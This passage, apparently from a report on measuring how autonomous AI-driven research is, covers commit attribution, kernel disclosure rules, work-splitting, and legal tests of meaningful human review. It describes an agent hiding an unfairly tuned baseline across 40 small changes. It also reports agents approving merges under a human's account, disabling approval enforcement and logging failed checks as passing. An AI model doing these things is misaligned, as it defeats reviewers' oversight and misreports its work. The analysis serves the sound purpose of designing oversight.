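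Code from an agent fits these clauses awkwardly. Clause (c) requires that another person has already certified the work, and an agent is not a person. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add sign-offs, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the DCO. Clause (b) depends on the licence of earlier work, which is hard to establish for the output of a model trained on vast amounts of code. Under clause (a), the remaining option, an engineer who rewrote half of an agent's draft clearly created part of it, but the certificate doesn't make clear whether an engineer who typed a one-line request did.

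The kernel's policy also makes the person who submits AI-generated code responsible for reviewing all of it, a duty the certificate doesn't include. A sign-off on an agent's kernel patch is therefore reasonable evidence that a person accepted this duty, but it doesn't show that they carried it out.

### Disclosure rules in open-source projects

If names and sign-offs don't reveal AI use, a project can ask contributors to disclose it. The Linux kernel tried this for about half a year. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a meeting of maintainers in late 2025, where the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus and promised to draft one, but didn't commit to enforcing it. The version of the policy released with Linux 7.0, which is also in the kernel documentation, asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI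 tool and model version, to help track how AI's role in development was changing.

In October 2026 Levin himself proposed dropping the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued that clear expectations are still necessary even if some people don't follow them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. By 5 November the published policy no longer had a section on attribution.

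Pinchart had a point, since a rule can influence honest contributors even when it produces poor statistics. But the maintainers mostly wanted the information for reviewing patches, not for statistics. In a July 2026 mailing-list thread about removing the requirement, one said he used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, and another agreed, adding that he didn't care about "stats". A note at submission is enough for that purpose. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that developers agreed to move the disclosure to the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

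A cover letter doesn't normally become part of the repository. LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether a serious defect came from AI-generated code. This is largely right about the Git history, although a tag was already a poor guide, since most AI-assisted work probably lacked one. An assessor can sometimes recover the disclosure from the mailing list. Brauner's patch, for instance, includes the identifier of the email in which he first sent it.

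Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, adds that kernel developers have secured a budget for running Meta's language models on patches. The models review the patches and also write and edit commit messages, so a clear explanation in a commit message is now weaker evidence that the named author understood the change.

Posch contrasts the kernel with most open-source projects, which she says ban or heavily restrict AI contributions because of poor quality, copyright and licensing. In 2025 QEMU, a computer emulator project, adopted a policy of declining contributions believed to contain AI-generated content. The copyright status of such content was unsettled, so the project doubted that contributors could honestly certify the DCO. A ban may well reduce the amount of AI code, but it also makes a missing disclosure less informative, because anyone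 who used AI anyway has a strong reason not to mention it.

### Why visible marks give only a minimum

The best available count of visible marks of AI use comes from the open-source study by Bodkin and colleagues, whose review rates appear in the previous section. They checked whether a known agent account opened each pull request, whether its branch name began with an agent's usual prefix, and whether its first twelve commits contained agents' names or standard phrases. They counted AI use as traceable if a pull request had at least one of these signs, and 17% did in the second quarter of 2026.

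Branch names are the weakest sign, because a person can give a branch the same prefix. Among pull requests identified by branch name alone, the researchers found supporting evidence for 95% and 98% of those with two of the prefixes, but only 49% and 42% of those with two others. Requiring supporting evidence lowers the headline share by only 0.11 percentage points.

Missed AI use is a much bigger problem than false alarms. The method misses unmarked tools, squashed commits, and suggestions that a person accepts inside an editor. The average share of pull requests with marks, weighting repositories by their number of core contributors, rose from 3.0% in the last quarter of 2025 to 16.8% in the second quarter of 2026. More use of agents presumably explains much of this increase, but more consistent marking would also raise the figure.

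The 17% is a minimum for the share of pull requests in this sample that involved AI. The share of code that AI wrote could be lower, because one marked commit puts a whole pull request in the AI group, including any parts a person wrote. The visible share across all open-source AI projects could also be lower, because the researchers left out organisations with almost no visible AI use, reasoning that their tools or policies probably hid it.

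Bodkin and colleagues also cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The 17% figure is a share of pull requests in public repositories, whereas the 75% is a share of mostly private code at three companies that build coding agents and encourage their staff to use them. Dividing 17 by 75 therefore does not show that visible marks reveal about 23% of AI use. The gap between the figures may come partly from hidden AI use and partly from a real difference in how people work, and the figures alone are not enough to separate the two.

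An assessor should therefore not treat unmarked work as human. It is safer to sort work into three groups: work with evidence of an agent, work with positive evidence of human authorship, and work of unknown origin. The last group will be large in most repositories, and reporting its size separately is more honest than adding it to the human total.

### Recording authorship line by line

Git can show which commit last changed each line of a file, but if the line came from a wrapper, that commit carries a human name. A line-level authorship record would show which lines came from an agent. Each time an agent edited a file, its software would store which lines the agent had inserted and in which session (one continuous run of work between a person and the agent). If a person later changed one of those lines, the record would mark it as mixed. The record would need to stay attached to the lines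 when someone moved them, renamed the file or squashed the commits.

Such a record would work well only if every tool logged what it wrote. A line copied from a chatbot in a browser would have no entry, and software that labeled it "human" by default would repeat the original error line by line. For AI use on a developer's own machine, Bodkin and colleagues see no complete solution. The options they list are voluntary participation, internal audits, close monitoring of machines, and programs that guess from the text whether AI wrote it.

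A more modest proposal came up in the replies to Corbet. The developer Konstantin Ryabitsev had set up his agent to add a note such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]" to each commit, listing the parts of the work it had done. The note is less detailed than a record of every line, but it takes almost no effort to produce and includes design, which a record of lines would miss. Its main weakness is that it relies on the agent's own description of what it did.

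### A month of commits compared with agent sessions

An AI company usually has logs of its agents' sessions that outsiders lack. An assessor can use these logs to check directly who wrote the committed code. In a hypothetical example, three researchers and one agent account merged 20,000 new lines in a month. For each line, except blank lines and those too short to identify, the assessor searched the logs for a session that had inserted the same line into the same file before the commit.

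| Commit author | Lines merged | Written by an agent, unchanged | Written by an agent, then edited by a person | No matching session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 9,000 | 7,400 | 800 | 800 |
| Researcher B | 6,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Researcher C | 3,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Agent account | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20,000 | 15,400 | 1,600 | 3,000 |

Of the 20,000 lines, 18,000 (90%) were committed under human names. If commits containing 3,000 of researcher A's lines also have a co-author line naming the agent, counting those lines as AI work reduces the human share to 75%. Someone with only the repository could not refine this estimate further. The session logs, however, show that an agent wrote 15,400 lines (77%) that nobody changed. Only 3,000 lines (15%) have no agent source, and also counting the agent-written lines that people edited as human work would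 raise the human share to 23%.

Even the 15% may not all be human-written. Some of those lines may have come from a tool whose sessions the company doesn't log, or from someone else's published code. The matching can also attribute human work to the agent. If a researcher pastes in her own function and asks the agent to put it in the right file, the log will show the agent as its author. An agent that reformats an old file can likewise appear to have written years-old code. Before relying on the result, the assessor should read a random sample of lines from each column alongside the sessions they came from.

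The fall from 90% to between 15% and 23% corrects the claim about who wrote the code, but it doesn't show that the researchers failed to supervise. Researcher A may have read all 7,400 unchanged lines and found nothing to fix.

### When human and agent both contributed

One developer in the July thread asked how much AI help should require an "Assisted-by" tag. His examples included a patch that an AI model produced from a single request and one that a model wrote but the developer then reviewed carefully. The tag would have looked the same on both, and a count of lines has a similar weakness.

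Suppose a researcher rewrites 500 lines of an agent's 1,000-line draft, so that each wrote half the lines. Calling the work half human understates her part if her changes give the baseline the same tuning as the agent's preferred method, which may reverse the finding, and overstates it if she only renames variables and tidies the comments. Either way, the rewriting is good evidence that she read at least those parts of the draft, and better evidence than an approval would be. But if she told the agent to make the same changes, the log would list all 1,000 lines as the agent's. Her part would appear only in her instructions, and an assessor who counted lines without reading the instructions would miss it.

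A detailed design creates a greater mismatch. A researcher might write four pages that fix the data, baseline, tuning budget, measure of success and program structure, then have an agent turn them into 2,000 lines of code. The agent wrote every line, as it would have after a one-line request. But on Epoch AI's scale, the work with the detailed design fits level 3, where AI does large chunks under close direction, while the work from a one-line request could be level 4 or 5. Ryabitsev's note would show the difference by leaving out "design".

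The opposite case is harder to detect. A researcher asks an agent which experiment to run, takes its advice, and types the code by hand. Git correctly lists her as the author, and no agent session contains the code, so only the conversation would show that the agent made the most important decision. An assessor can handle all of these cases by recording separately who chose the approach, who wrote the code, and who changed it afterwards, and by entering "unknown" where the evidence is insufficient.

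## Choosing a unit of work that splitting cannot change

Even when we know who wrote each line and who chose the approach, we still have to choose what to count. The same month of work can be counted as a few projects, dozens of pull requests or thousands of lines, and AI's share may differ with each. Whoever directs an agent can also decide how many pieces to split its work into, but often leaves that decision to the agent.

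### How every piece can pass while nobody judges the whole

Suppose an agent plans and runs a project that compares a new training method with the current one, and submits it as 40 changes of 150 lines each. A person approves each change in three minutes, for a total of two hours. Change 12 sets up the current method with five tuning attempts, and change 23 sets up the new method with fifty. Each change, read alone, is tidy code that matches its description. The comparison is unfair, but a reviewer would have to read the two changes side by side to notice, and the approval process doesn't require that. Change 40 contains the summary, which reports that the new method won. The reviewer checks the summary's numbers against the results and finds that they match.

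A poor choice of experiment is even harder to catch, because the agent chose the experiment before writing the first change, and the choice doesn't appear in any of the changes. Even if three minutes is enough to read 150 lines, the reviewer has spent two hours on forty small questions without considering whether the experiment was worth running, whether its design was fair, or whether the conclusion follows.

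Engineers have good reason to split their work. A small change is easier to understand, a failed test points to fewer lines, and the team can undo one piece without losing the others. An agent that submitted all 6,000 lines at once would probably get a worse review. So the number of pieces is no evidence either way about whether anyone judged the design. Better evidence would be a response to the project as a whole, such as a plan that someone sent back or a message asking why the current method got only five attempts.

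### What the unit does to the figure

Suppose the same company also finished ten researcher-led projects that month, with four changes each. The agent then produced 40 of the 80 changes (50%) and 1 of the 11 projects (9%). If any human approval makes a change human-led, the agent is credited with none of the changes. The last four rows of the table use invented amounts to show how different weightings would affect the result for the same month.

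| Measure | Agent-led | Human-led | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Projects | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Changes, if any approval makes them human-led | 0 | 80 | 0% |
| Lines of code | 6,000 | 2,000 | 75% |
| Days a skilled person would need without AI | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Hours of computing | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Importance, in points from a research lead | 2 | 38 | 5% |

The choice of unit can raise or lower the agent's share. If the agent had submitted its project as 80 changes of 75 lines, it would have made 80 of 120 changes, or 67%. If it had submitted the project as a single change, it would have made 1 of 41, or about 2%. Its share by project is 9% in both cases. A company that counts changes can therefore make its work look highly automated by having its agents submit many small changes, or human by having them submit everything in one.

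Bodkin and colleagues cite two figures, 75% or more for new code and 26% for R&D work that Claude leads. The unit of work also explains part of the gap between them, but it can't explain the whole gap because writing code and leading research are different activities.

A fixed list of task types, like the one behind Anthropic's index, gives some protection against splitting, since dividing the same work into more commits adds no new types. But someone has to decide how finely to divide the list. Epoch AI split a task when its parts "would plausibly be automated at very different times", and made finer divisions around tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. This is a sensible way to see where automation has reached, but a simple percentage of tasks automated would then depend on how many entries the list has for coding and how many for judgement.

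### Weighting by lines, labour, compute or importance

Measuring work by lines, labour or computing has a clear advantage over counting changes, because the total stays the same however someone divides the work. A project of 6,000 lines has the same total whether it is submitted as one change or forty. But a weighting doesn't determine who led the work. If the company labels each change as human because a person approved it, the agent's share is 0% by lines too. An assessor has to decide who led the whole project before applying any weight.

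Lines of code are the easiest weight to collect but probably the worst guide to research. OpenAI says the amount of code its research teams generate is hard to interpret because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a guess that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, since AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". An agent would also increase its share of the lines by rewriting a function the project already has.

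Labour time is closer to what most readers want to know. The usual method is to estimate how long a person would have needed to do the same work without AI. In an analysis of contributions to the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Epoch AI warns that such estimates from AI judges give only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built it differently. Splitting can also distort the estimate if the judge looks at one change at a time. The judge may count the time needed to understand the project once for every change, or leave out the planning because no single change contains it. It should therefore estimate the whole project at once.

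Measuring work by the hours people actually spent on it would produce a very different result. The agent's project in the example took two hours of human time, so it would count for almost nothing beside thirty days of human-led work. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. A measure based on human hours could therefore show research becoming more human as agents take over everything else.

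Chan and colleagues consider the distribution of computing power and the capital share relatively straightforward for companies to track. The capital share is the part of R&D spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to labour. It needs no unit of work, so splitting can't affect it, but for the same reason it can't classify any particular project. Computing power can be divided among projects, although one large training run may outweigh a hundred small experiments. Its distribution can also change for reasons unrelated to whether people or agents lead the work. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which left the total largely unchanged. If agents led more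 of one kind of work than the other, the share of agent-led work, weighted by computing, would have changed that week even if supervision had stayed the same.

Readers would ideally want work weighted by importance, and that weight is the hardest to defend. In the example, one of the human-led projects might have changed the recipe for the company's next model, which would justify most of the 38 points. But the research lead who awards the points may know which projects an agent ran and may prefer a particular final figure. Rating the projects before anyone labels them as agent-led or human-led would reduce this problem, as would using three or four broad grades instead of points. Chan and colleagues' narrower proposal is to track how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. This avoids grading everything, though someone still has to judge which decisions are high-stakes.

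Chan and colleagues conclude that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. A reasonable combination to publish is the share of projects that agents led, both unweighted and weighted by estimated labour. In the example, these shares are 9% and 25%. The weighted share is higher because the agent's one project was larger than average.

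### Defining a contribution by purpose and effect

If the company counts projects, the share depends on what it calls a project. If it calls the agent's 40 changes four projects, the share rises from 9% to 4 of 14, or 29%. The best available definition comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who define a contribution as a "meaningful unit of R&D work" that has an accountable person or team and changes the organisation's "products or beliefs". Their examples are a completed experiment with its conclusions, a change to a training recipe, the integration of a new dataset, and the optimisation of a system. They wrote the definition for their proposed comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors.

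Purpose and effect define a contribution, regardless of its size or how it was produced. It may include hundreds of commits or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did. Under this definition, the 40 changes are one contribution because they serve one comparison and lead to one conclusion. Bodkin and colleagues note that most contributions consist of several pull requests, but their study counts pull requests because outsiders can see them.

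The definition works well for failed experiments. Suppose an agent tests thirty variants of an idea, none of them helps, and the team drops the idea without merging any code. A count of commits to the shared code would miss this work. It is a contribution because it changed what the team believes, and it is one contribution rather than thirty because all the runs tested the same idea. If nobody had looked at the results, the runs would have changed neither products nor beliefs, and would not count.

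How to count routine maintenance is less clear. An agent may update the version numbers of outside software two hundred times in a month. Each update changes the product slightly, but few people would call it a meaningful unit of research. It seems fair to count a month of updates to one system as a single contribution, provided the assessor does the same for updates people make by hand.

Defining a unit of work by its purpose can also give a different result from defining it by its effect. An agent might write a data-cleaning tool for one experiment, and five other teams might then adopt it. The tool was written as part of the experiment, but it has changed the work of six teams. It seems best to count it once, with the experiment, and to count a new contribution only if someone later develops it for general use. Otherwise the count would rise each time another team adopted the tool, even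 if no one had done more work.

The most serious problem is that the definition requires an accountable person. If one agent starts a line of research and another accepts the result, no human directed or accepted the work, so a strict reading of the definition excludes it. This does little harm in an audit, since an auditor who found such work would presumably treat the missing person as a finding. But a statistic based on the definition would omit exactly the work that belongs at level 5 of Epoch AI's scale, where AI is autonomous. For counting, it is therefore better to drop accountability from the definition and record the responsible person in a separate field that allows "nobody" as an entry.

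Applying the word "meaningful" still takes judgement, and assessors will sometimes disagree about where a contribution begins and ends. Commits are much easier to identify, but anyone with an agent can double the number of them in an afternoon, which is a worse fault in a measure than some disagreement between assessors.

### How the law treats splitting

Legislators and courts have faced the same problem with rules that apply only above a certain size. Banks in the United States have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a customer with $18,000 might avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of two days. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another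 US law or the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because those are the day's takings does not commit this offence.

A separate rule adds cash transactions together whatever the customer's motive. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation*, multiple transactions "shall be treated as a single transaction" if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, and a weekend deposit counts on the next business day. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers the rule, considered a case in which a customer wired money to the same person through two agents of one company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other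 transaction, but the company knew about both. Since the rule depends on what the institution knows, the agents' ignorance should not prevent the two sums from being added together.

Under US government purchasing rules, whether officials may split a purchase depends on their reason for splitting it. Officials can use lighter procedures for smaller purchases. Since 1 October 2025, the limits have been $15,000 for "micro-purchases" and $350,000 for "simplified acquisition", according to GSA, which buys for much of the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 13* (2026) forbids officials to break down a larger requirement into several purchases "merely to" use the simplified procedures, or to avoid requirements that apply above the micro-purchase limit. A plainer version, announced in September 2025 in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Part 13* (2025),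 keeps "merely" in its rule against dividing requirements. The underlying statute, in Title 41 of the U.S. Code, says that a purchase above the simplified limit "may not be divided into several purchases or contracts for lesser amounts" to use those procedures. None of these texts requires bad faith, but an office that buys chairs twice in a year because it hired staff twice has a reason other than the limit.

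European Union law on environmental assessment depends much less on motive. The city of Madrid divided the reconstruction of its ring road into 15 sub-projects. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than five kilometres of existing road. Only one sub-project exceeded that length, although the whole scheme was far longer. The city said it had never intended to avoid the EU directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), did not need to decide whether that was true. It held that the directive's purpose "cannot be circumvented by the splitting of projects", and that projects must not all escape assessment when they are likely to have significant effects "taken together". It left the Spanish court to decide whether the works belonged together, based in particular on "their geographical proximity, their similarities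 and their interactions".

A later case shows that a rule can count the pieces together without forbidding them. Italian law limited each oil and gas exploration permit to 750 square kilometres. Global Petroleum applied for four adjacent permits, each slightly below the limit, for a total of about 3,000 square kilometres. The Puglia region argued that the limit should apply to each company as well as to each permit. In its *Judgment in Case C-110/20 Regione Puglia* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed a country to grant several permits to one company, but required the authorities to assess the cumulative effect of projects likely to affect the environment significantly. It also required that the combined area suit the best possible exploration, technically and economically.

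### Adding the pieces together without proving intent

A rule that requires proof of intent suits punishment, because it protects people who split things for ordinary reasons, but it is a poor basis for measuring research. Most teams divide their work for good engineering reasons, and an agent may divide it without any person having chosen the pieces, so an assessor who had to prove an evasive purpose would almost never combine anything. The 40 changes would stay separate, and the figure would be as misleading as if someone had planned it. If the assessor always adds the pieces together, the result is the same whether or not the team meant to mislead, and nobody has to be accused. Proof of intent should matter only when penalising a company for manipulating its figures.

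The Puglia judgment is the closest model. A company can keep reviewing agents' work in small changes, as good practice recommends, while the assessor rates the whole contribution. The Madrid criteria need some adapting, since two changes in the same folder can be unrelated. For research, the better test is whether the changes answer the same question, and whether the conclusion would be in doubt without them.

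English courts have applied the EU directive to cases near this boundary. The Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting* describes a 2013 decision about a renewable energy plant and a heat and power plant about a kilometre away, with an underground pipe to carry fuel between them. The Court of Appeal held that they should have been treated as one project. In another case, which Hawkins summarises, the same court held that a relief road and a housing development were not a single project merely because they might have a cumulative effect. The authorities still had to consider that effect when they assessed each one.

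The same distinction helps with research. If an agent writes a new dataset filter and then trains a model only to test the filter, the filter and the training run count as one contribution, like the plants with the pipe. If one team improves the data, another separately improves the training software, and the next model benefits from both, the improvements are two contributions with a joint effect.

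Under the cash rules, a bank's duty depends on what it knows. Under a similar rule, a company that keeps no link between its agents' sessions could say it didn't know the pieces belonged together. Each change should therefore carry an identifier for the request or plan that led to it, whichever agent or account submits it. Time limits also allow splitting. A bank customer can wait until the next business day, and a monthly count would divide a three-month project into three. It is better to count the whole contribution in the month when the team accepts its conclusion or starts to use the result, and to list unfinished work separately.

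Research figures also need a safeguard against combining work, which can distort them as much as splitting can. These laws mostly don't need one, since making a larger cash deposit, for example, doesn't avoid a report. But a company could describe everything its agents did for the next model as one contribution, and call it human-led because a person set the goal. The test of a shared question also guards against this, since choosing the training data and speeding up the software answer different questions. An outside assessor could redraw the boundaries for a random sample of contributions and publish how much the figure changes. If the assessor decided that two of the ten human-led projects in the example were one project, the agent's share would rise from 9% to 10%, a small change compared with the range from 0% to 75% in the table.

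## Setting how deep a review must go

After deciding which changes belong to one contribution, an assessor has to decide how closely a person must have examined it for the work to count as supervised. Software teams have no common standard for this. The closest precedent is in data protection law, where a company's duties can depend on whether a person took a real part in a decision that a computer produced.

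### Human involvement in automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the loss of a welfare benefit. Because of the word "solely", the restriction no longer applies if a person takes part in the decision, so a company may be tempted to add someone who confirms whatever the computer produced. A cap on automated research would give companies the same motive.

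The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this route in joint guidance on the article. Under the guidance, a company cannot avoid the rule "by fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply computer-generated profiles without actually influencing the result. The review must be more than a "token gesture", so the person needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. Companies should also record how much humans are involved and at what stage, and an assessor of AI research would want to know much the same.

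In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers received a notice and lost significant income. Uber described the deactivations as final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court rejected Uber's argument that it had a "human in the loop", finding on the facts that the human reviews were "only a symbolic act". The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated, even though people had reviewed them.

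The case is a useful model because the court examined the substance of the review, not just whether one had taken place. But the drivers had a strong reason to sue because they had lost their income. An agent's badly designed experiment rarely harms anyone in particular, so a nominal approval of it will probably go unchallenged unless an auditor looks for it.

The United Kingdom has since put the idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that from 5 February 2026 the Act replaced a general prohibition that had narrow exceptions with a more permissive system based on safeguards. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* notes that the rules apply only to significant decisions about a person. They therefore don't cover AI research,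 but their definition of human involvement is worth borrowing.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been working out what "meaningful" requires. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance released for consultation on 31 March, includes new material on deciding whether a process falls under the rules. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* interprets the ICO's position for employers as requiring that someone be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

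Defining meaningful human involvement doesn't ensure that organisations practise it. The ICO examined how more than 30 employers used automated tools in recruitment, and A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) also refers to "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement".

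The move from banning automated decisions to requiring safeguards may reduce one cause of empty review. Under a ban, a company that cannot show human involvement has to stop, so it has a strong reason to appoint a symbolic reviewer. It has less reason to pretend if it may automate the decision with added safeguards. Similarly, a duty to disclose autonomous research should give developers less reason to collect empty approvals than a cap on such research would.

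### What the legal tests have in common

These rules share four elements: competence, information beyond the machine's output, authority to change the result, and actual use of that authority. All four can apply to a review of an agent's research, though some are easier to establish than others.

The competence a reviewer needs depends on the work. If the contribution is a research finding, the reviewer has to be able to judge the finding as well as the code. An engineer who can spot a memory leak may not know that a small model's scores vary too much between runs for a half-point gain to show an improvement.

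Many reviews of agents' work probably fail because the reviewer has too little information. An agent that runs an experiment usually also writes the summary, and a reviewer who reads only the summary has nothing to compare it with. The reviewer could find independent grounds to disagree in the raw results, the settings for each run, or their own knowledge of how well the old method normally performs.

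A reviewer's actual authority depends on timing and seniority. A reviewer with the formal power to reject an experiment can no longer change much if the team has already used its conclusion to train the next model. A junior employee who has to approve the research director's favourite project has the authority on paper, but an assessor should ask whether anyone in that position has ever refused.

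Actual use of authority is the hardest element to establish from a single approval, because a careful reviewer also approves good work. The plans a reviewer has rejected and the runs they have stopped over several months are better evidence. If a reviewer approves a hundred contributions unchanged, the agent's work may have been very good, but the company needs other evidence that the reviewer was using their authority.

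### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring algorithms, shows what can happen when companies apply such a test to themselves. Employers who screen candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias, and must publish a summary of the audit. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. The city's rules define these tools narrowly, roughly as those whose output outweighs every other factor or overrules a conclusion people reached by other means.

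Each employer initially decides for itself whether its recruiters play a large enough part in hiring that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to publish its reasoning. A job applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that its recruiters' judgment outweighs the tool's output.

An AI developer that reports what share of its research is autonomous has similar freedom if it alone decides which approvals count. A low figure could mean that people supervised most of the work, or that the developer counted any click of approval as supervision. For readers to tell which, the developer would have to publish its standard for a sufficient review and the number of contributions it moved out of the autonomous class because they met that standard.

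### How the Claude Code team matches review to risk

The team that builds Claude Code at Anthropic has looked for the least human review that keeps its software reliable. Wang (2026) describes the policy in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with two colleagues. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. In Anthropic's main repository, which is separate, changes per day rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September, and the team says reading line by line is extremely difficult, if not impossible, at that pace.

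Claude runs the tests on a change, and a second agent reviews the code without seeing Claude's conversation, which could influence it. After the pull request opens, a group of agents looks for bugs, other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and a separate review covers security. Unresolved findings block the merge. After these automated checks, a classifier reads the change and decides whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people.

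Some parts of the code always need a human reviewer. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's response to the post, lists billing, the automatic updater, and the files that control the tests. After a merge, Anthropic's staff use the new version first, and the team can switch a feature off or restore the earlier code. The goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, "who can be the author", without more incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo).

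This is a sensible way to allocate attention in a software product, but its risk categories would need rethinking for research. Changing one number in a settings file looks minor if the concern is crashes or stolen data, but if that number is the tuning budget for a baseline, the change may decide the outcome of an experiment. A research team that copied the tiers would need its classifier to flag changes that could alter a conclusion, as well as those that could break something.

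### What an agent's approval counts for

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced the company's automated reviewer in March 2026, said the reviewer would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". Eight months later, Anthropic released Claude Ship, whose agents review and fix pull requests and approve those that a team's policy allows (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). Cornelißen's *Claude Ship* (2026) points out that GitHub had given its own agent, Copilot, a similar power in September.

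Each team writes the rules for these approvals in a policy file. According to the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the file can set how many people must approve a change, which it calls "seats", and separately whether Claude may approve it. Billing code might need two people, for example, and test data one. Claude's approval doesn't fill a person's seat, and paddo describes the same rule in the Claude Code team's own process.

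If a GitHub repository requires one approving review, Claude's review can satisfy that requirement. According to the documentation, a policy can also let Claude approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because giving it permission to approve doesn't start a review. So "approved" on a pull request may mean that a person read the work, that an agent read it, or that an agent applied a rule to it. An assessor has to check which account gave each approval before assigning any review depth.

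The account that approved a change may not show who reviewed it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines twelve weeks of development at Bashi AI, a financial technology start-up that was preparing for a security audit. From 3 October, all 263 non-bot merges into the main branch passed a rule requiring approval from someone other than the author. In 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account, and GitHub showed it as the lead's own.

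During this period, agents submitted every approval that the lead's account gave to a colleague's pull request. The lead may have considered some of these changes and told an agent to approve them, or may have known nothing about them. Manji concludes that the records cannot show who decided. In such cases, an assessor should record the review depth as unknown and look for the instruction that led the agent to approve.

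Manji also found that the agents had switched off enforcement of the rule around individual merges, and that a merge script had recorded failed checks as passing. This was one small company, and most teams presumably manage their permissions differently. Still, a company that relies on required approvals as evidence of supervision should be able to show that its agents could not give those approvals in a person's name or suspend the requirement.

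### The person who launched the agent

Both the Claude Code team's goal and the product's policy file allow the author of a pull request to be the only human involved. If a policy requires one person, the author can be that person. If it requires none, a bot's pull request can merge without anyone having looked at it.

The person named as a pull request's author may have done very little of the work. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command that saves the user's pending changes, opens a pull request in the user's name, reviews the code, and fixes the problems that the agent judges to be valid. The agent then watches the pull request for up to seven days and deals with failed tests and reviewers' comments. Osmani regards the user as the architect of this process, who defines what to build and what standard it must meet before merging. Some users will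 do that, but others may type a one-line request, run the command, and return to a pull request that an agent has written, reviewed and corrected under their name.

It is reasonable to hold the person who launches AI work responsible for it, and the Claude Code team has a maxim for this, "You land it, you own it". Responsibility gives people a reason to examine the work, as engineers' seals and auditors' signatures are meant to do, but it is not evidence that they examined it. When classifying the work, an assessor should treat the launch as a request and credit that person with review only if they did something more, such as writing a detailed plan or questioning a result.

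A launcher who is also the only reviewer knows what the work was for and can notice that an agent has answered a different question. But a launcher who wanted a particular result has less reason to doubt it, and no colleague will challenge it. The ladder proposed below therefore measures what a person examined, and an assessor should note separately whether that person was independent of the work.

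### Why a safe change can still be autonomous

Wang and colleagues object to judging review by human reading. They call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would catch it. This argument is serious because people miss faults in code they have read, and an automated test can catch the same fault every time.

The team's figures give the argument some support. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. An exact doubling and an exact 40% fall would mean 20% more reverted pull requests, but the post gives only a minimum for each figure, so the number could have risen or fallen. Better models, easier tasks or smaller changes could also have reduced the share, and a fault that the team repaired with a new change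 would not count as a revert.

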